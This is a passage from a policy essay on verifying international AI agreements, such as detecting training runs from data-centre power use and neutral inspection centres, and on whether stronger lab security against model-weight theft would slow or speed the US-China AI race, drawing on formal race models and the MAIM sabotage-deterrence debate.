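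The first layer could be very expensive. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise checks might need a sensor on every chip. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less accurate.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a breach of a limit on training than a breach of a ban on theft, because more people would know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 287 people did. For a theft known to ten intelligence officers, the chance would be less than 10%, and intelligence officers are probably more loyal than engineers.

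Intelligence gathering is an awkward way to verify any pact against theft, because a spy sent to check on a rival's laboratory may also be able to copy its model weights.

Agreements on methods would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some of the 28 are not ready to use. A foreign reviewer who read a laboratory's training code would also learn many of its best ideas.

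### Inspection on neutral hardware

The most ambitious answer to that problem is a data centre that both sides build and guard together. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, explain how it would work:

1. While a developer's computers are working, they produce short codes that commit the developer to particular weights, data and software without revealing them.
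2. The developer later sends the full material, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. The centre recalculates the codes. If they match, the developer has sent the same material that its computers used.
4. The centre runs the other side's tests on the material, and only the results leave the building.

The design protects weights better than insights. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, so they could leak only a tiny fraction of a two-terabyte model, which is 16 trillion bits. But 1,000 bits could hold a paragraph of compressed English, which is enough for some valuable ideas. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from preparing for them, but makes it harder for them to know what the results reveal. The centre would hold both countries' most valuable models, so it would need the strongest security of any building in the industry.

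The two sides would also have to trust the centre's chips, but nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues suggest that simpler devices outside the chips, which both sides could make together in older factories, might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, provided researchers can solve a long list of technical problems. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Neither group had built the full system it described.

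### Tests and prototypes in 2026

The best recent results come from using power meters to detect AI training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' questions produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. The method needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second.

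When the operator did not try to hide, the method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the best disguise the researchers found, it caught at least 87% of runs over a day of watching. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A country that trained in secret could therefore need about two to almost four times as many chips, which would be harder to hide.

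These figures come from simulated data centres, and other work with a regular rhythm can cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues cite two experiments on real chips. In one, a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In the other, readings from the chips themselves identified training 98% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip.

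The sensors for that work came from Amodo, a hardware company with a commercial interest in verification, which is building a pilot system on a rack of H200s. The system will tap the network and rerun declared work to see whether the answers match, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a team of government-funded attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The field most needs test sites that publish their failures, since most of these designs have never faced a serious attacker.

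The field is still small. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls verification an "orphaned problem", which influential people have noticed but nobody has taken charge of, and describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley that tried to divide up the work. Verification has drawn some interest in China too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, discusses independent checks that would not expose weights or trade secrets, but warns that the record of arms control offers "only limited guidance".

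### Could checks on chips catch a thief?

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it, so a system that accounted for chips could also help enforce a ban on theft. A state that had to declare every large use of its chips could not offer a stolen model to millions of people without lying about what it was running. If the victim suspected theft, a neutral data centre could compare the two models and report only whether they matched.

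This would not catch a spy agency that used a stolen model secretly. Baker and colleagues' design covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but Moonshot recommends a minimum of only sixty-four for Kimi K3. At about a kilowatt each, sixty-four chips would use less than 1% of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Those chips could fit in the basement of an ordinary office building and run the model for a few hundred analysts or hackers.

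## Would tighter security slow the AI race or speed it up?

Because a stolen model is easy to hide, the surest protection is to prevent the theft. Security strong enough to do that would also change how hard countries race. It would let a leader slow down without losing its place, but it would also make winning more valuable, because nobody could copy the winner. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how long the lead is and how much a loser could otherwise copy.

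### The case that security slows the race

The argument has three premises: making a powerful model safe takes time, a leader will take that time only if its rivals can't overtake it in the meantime, and theft shortens the lead. If all three are true, better security gives the leader more time for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. The worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research on its own, because the victim would then have to race to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner's description of laboratory security is two years old, but the danger of such a theft has grown because AI now does much more of the research.

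Theft also puts a dangerous model in more hands. If each owner of a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% with two owners and 40% with ten.

Current proposals for slowing down depend heavily on the size of the lead. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for "pacing", which means building AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. It argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei would have democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Under that limit, a two-month lead would not allow a one-year delay.

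Amodei relies heavily on export controls to protect the lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei’s September essay asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports safety talks with China as long as the export controls stay. Anthropic had argued in May that enforcing those controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help safety talks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures.

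Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead China could copy overnight is "functionally illusory", and that slowing down would give American laboratories time to secure themselves. Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing power, about nine to one, is more durable. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If theft wiped out its lead, the laboratory could rebuild a lead worth 12 months of Chinese progress in a little over 13 months, provided nobody stole the new lead as well.

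The most doubtful premise is that a leader would use its lead for safety. Even with a secure lead over China, Anthropic would still have to compete with OpenAI, which may be only weeks or months behind. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that face a high risk of disaster and would stop if and only if their rivals did. In the model, when firms can't monitor each other well, each waits for the others to stop first, and the race goes on. Leaders do sometimes slow down alone, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports one such case. But Amodei's November essay asks for legislation, which suggests that voluntary delays are not enough.

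A leader might also be able to slow down without a secure lead. The blog post *America First* speculates that if Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models, slowing American development would slow Chinese development too. Chinese developers also invent their own methods, so they would probably slow down rather than stop.

### The case that security speeds it up

The opposing argument is that tighter security would speed up the race by preventing countries from copying each other's AI. Countries race harder when they have more to gain by winning or more to lose by coming second. Copying reduces both, because a loser that can copy the winner's AI does not stay behind for long.

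In a forum post called *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so only philanthropists would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever finished first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to invest would be huge. Jordan is puzzled that investors still put $40 billion into OpenAI in one funding round, when spies could probably steal whatever it built.

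The likely explanation weakens the argument as it applies to firms. A spy agency's secret copy takes none of a company's customers, so preventing the theft would hardly increase the commercial reward for winning the race. The argument is stronger for governments, because a rival's secret copy reduces their military advantage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). When the states are certain that superintelligence is possible, the leader is confident and the laggard is desperate, so both race. With moderate uncertainty, a pause is rational in more cases. A mutual pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Anything that makes a win last longer, such as better protection against theft, should therefore make a pause harder to sustain. This is an inference, since the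 paper does not model theft.

A follower that can't copy has to do its own research, accept second place or damage the leader's project. Some Chinese developers don't want to be second. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu writes of having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one engineer's opinion, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects the Chinese government to refuse any pacing deal that leaves China permanently second. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American firms were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

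In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, rather than to a taste for risk alone. The game did not include theft, so it shows only that being behind can make people reckless. That could support either side of the argument, because theft helps a follower catch up but also threatens the leader's position.

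### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

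Suppose all the teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level by reducing its own safety to s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It stays back if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the main result, that a leader with a close rival has to take risks, and greater risks if the two are enemies.

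The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where a team's ability can be at most 2, twice what the team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

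In the two-team cases, knowledge of rivals makes this race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. This seems to favour secrecy, though the model doesn't include theft. Spying could be modelled as revealing abilities or, if the spy copies something, as shrinking Δ, and either would increase the risk in these cases.

The result about information depends on the team with the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. Two states still choose their level of safety, but the one with the better score only has a better chance of winning. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much better. If one state leads by half the score a state would gain by dropping every precaution, it wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6.

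More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. When states learn each other's abilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut their precautions to win. The first effect is stronger in a less decisive race, so openness is safer than secrecy there. In the paper's main illustration, secrecy becomes safer only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6.

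Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage as one way abilities could become public, but spies in their model don't copy a rival's technology. Tighter security would therefore make most races in the model more dangerous, because it would hide how far each side has got. They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. In the version where nobody knows any state's ability, safety can fall by half. Theft could have a similar effect, because a thief may run the stolen AI system carelessly.

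Historical examples suggest that secrecy can either speed up an arms race or slow it down. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Better intelligence might have prevented some of that race. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

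*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to supporting the view that security speeds up the race. In its model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. When the rivals are bitter enemies, a fairly capable laggard may deploy early while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a wider gap is always safer. If Stafford and colleagues' model is right, a theft that helps a desperate laggard catch up could make it more careful.

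A leader can also trade its know-how for a rival's restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. The model does not cover theft, but a laggard that can steal the discoveries has little reason to give anything up for them, so security would help keep such a deal possible.

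### A lead of twelve months, or two

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose one country is 12 months ahead in the race to an AI that can take over AI research, and theft would cut its lead to two months. Suppose also that full precautions take 12 months and the follower loses 1 point for each month it is behind.

| | Secure lead of 12 months | Lead of 2 months after theft |
|---|---|---|
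| How long the leader can pause before a follower at full speed draws level | 12 months | 2 months |
| Share of its precautions the follower must skip to draw level | All | One sixth |
| Safety the leader can afford, if e = 1 | 100% | 17% |
| What the follower loses by staying behind | 12 points | 2 points |

The first three rows support tighter security. If the leader is two months ahead, the follower can win by skipping a few precautions, so the leader must skip most of its own. If the follower moved at a quarter of its usual speed when it had nothing new to copy, the leader could pause for eight months instead of two, which is still too short for full precautions.

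The last row supports the other side. Suppose a crash programme carries a 3-point penalty for the follower and moves its research forward by four months. If the leader is secure, the programme reduces the follower's loss from 12 points to 8, which outweighs the penalty. If the follower can always get within two months of the leader by stealing, the programme gains it nothing while it remains behind, because it would be two months behind either way.

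Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety level, s = Δ/e, can combine the two effects if theft affects both Δ and e. Theft before the finish reduces Δ, the lead. Being able to copy the winner's AI after the finish reduces e, because losing is less terrible. If copying halved e, the leader's safety level would rise from 17% to 33%, still far below the 100% it would have with a secure lead. To reach 100%, e would have to fall by five sixths.

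With a shorter lead, better security can make the race more dangerous. If the lead would be only three months without theft, the leader can maintain a safety level of 25%. Theft that cuts the lead to two months and halves e, the harm from losing, raises that level to 33%. In general, security makes the leader safer if theft would have shortened the lead by a larger proportion than it reduced e.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

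A follower that can't copy might attack the leader's project instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence alone might dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all.
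2. Its rivals would therefore rather stop the project than let it finish.
3. They could do so fairly easily, by tampering with the training, hacking the power supply or, at worst, bombing the data centre.
4. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid to get there alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. They suggest making the threat more stable by building data centres away from cities and by agreeing on what counts as escalation.

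The theory depends on espionage. A state has to know what its rival is doing to decide whether to attack, and it can't attack quietly without a way in. Very strong security would remove both. Missiles could still reach a data centre, but using them could start a war.

Suppose a state would lose 100 points if its rival built superintelligence first, and that sabotage would certainly work but the state would lose 20 points to retaliation. The state should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival is about to succeed. If it can't observe the rival's progress and guesses 30%, it attacks, even though a spy might have told it that the rival was years away. If it guesses 10%, it doesn't attack, but a good spy could cause an attack by discovering that the rival was close. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous when a state's rivals already suspect that it is close to superintelligence.

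Critics have made three main objections to MAIM. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that progress towards superintelligence is too hard to observe, so a state could miss a breakthrough that needs no new data centre, or attack because of a false alarm. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project, and pointed out that no clear line marks when an attack would be justified. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence gives both sides a reason to wait because each threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM each threatens to strike before the other finishes its project, which can give both a reason to hurry.

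Later that year, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge, and that states should watch above all for a project that hands AI research over to AI. Such a project would need a lot of computing power and many people would know about it, so spies would have a fair chance of finding out. Delaying a project can also be useful, since it gives governments time to negotiate, and a state that has sabotaged a project once can threaten to do it again.

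The reply about spies is reasonable today because the leading laboratories are poorly defended, but it gets weaker as their security improves. If laboratories reached SL5, rivals would need inspections or some other way to find out what they were doing. The reply about clear lines is less convincing, because AI already does a growing share of AI research and no government has announced what share it would consider too much.

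### When each side is right

Security is most likely to slow the race if the leader has a long lead and theft would bring its rival close before the race ends. Epoch AI measures an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, which is somewhere between a long lead and a short one. In the example above, if theft would cut that gap to two months, security makes the leader safer unless copying the winner would remove more than about 70% of the harm from losing. Copying probably would not remove that much if a few months alone with superintelligence were enough for lasting dominance. If the winner's advantage builds up slowly, a loser who can copy may lose very little.

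The leader must also be willing to use its lead to improve safety. That probably requires rules that bind all its domestic competitors, or an agreement with them. Without either, security against China would protect the whole American industry, but its firms would keep racing each other.

Security is most likely to speed up the race if the lead is short and the follower expects to stay behind for good. The follower's expectations depend partly on what else the leader does. Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to Beijing's opposition to American containment. Singer adds that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until then, an American offer to share some of the benefits of advanced AI would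 give China a reason not to treat better American security as preparation for dominance.

The effect also depends on what the security protects. Protecting algorithmic insights requires a laboratory to keep its work secret, which also hides its progress, while protecting weights requires much less secrecy. A laboratory with a daily limit on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, could still tell a rival government what it was training and when it expected to finish.
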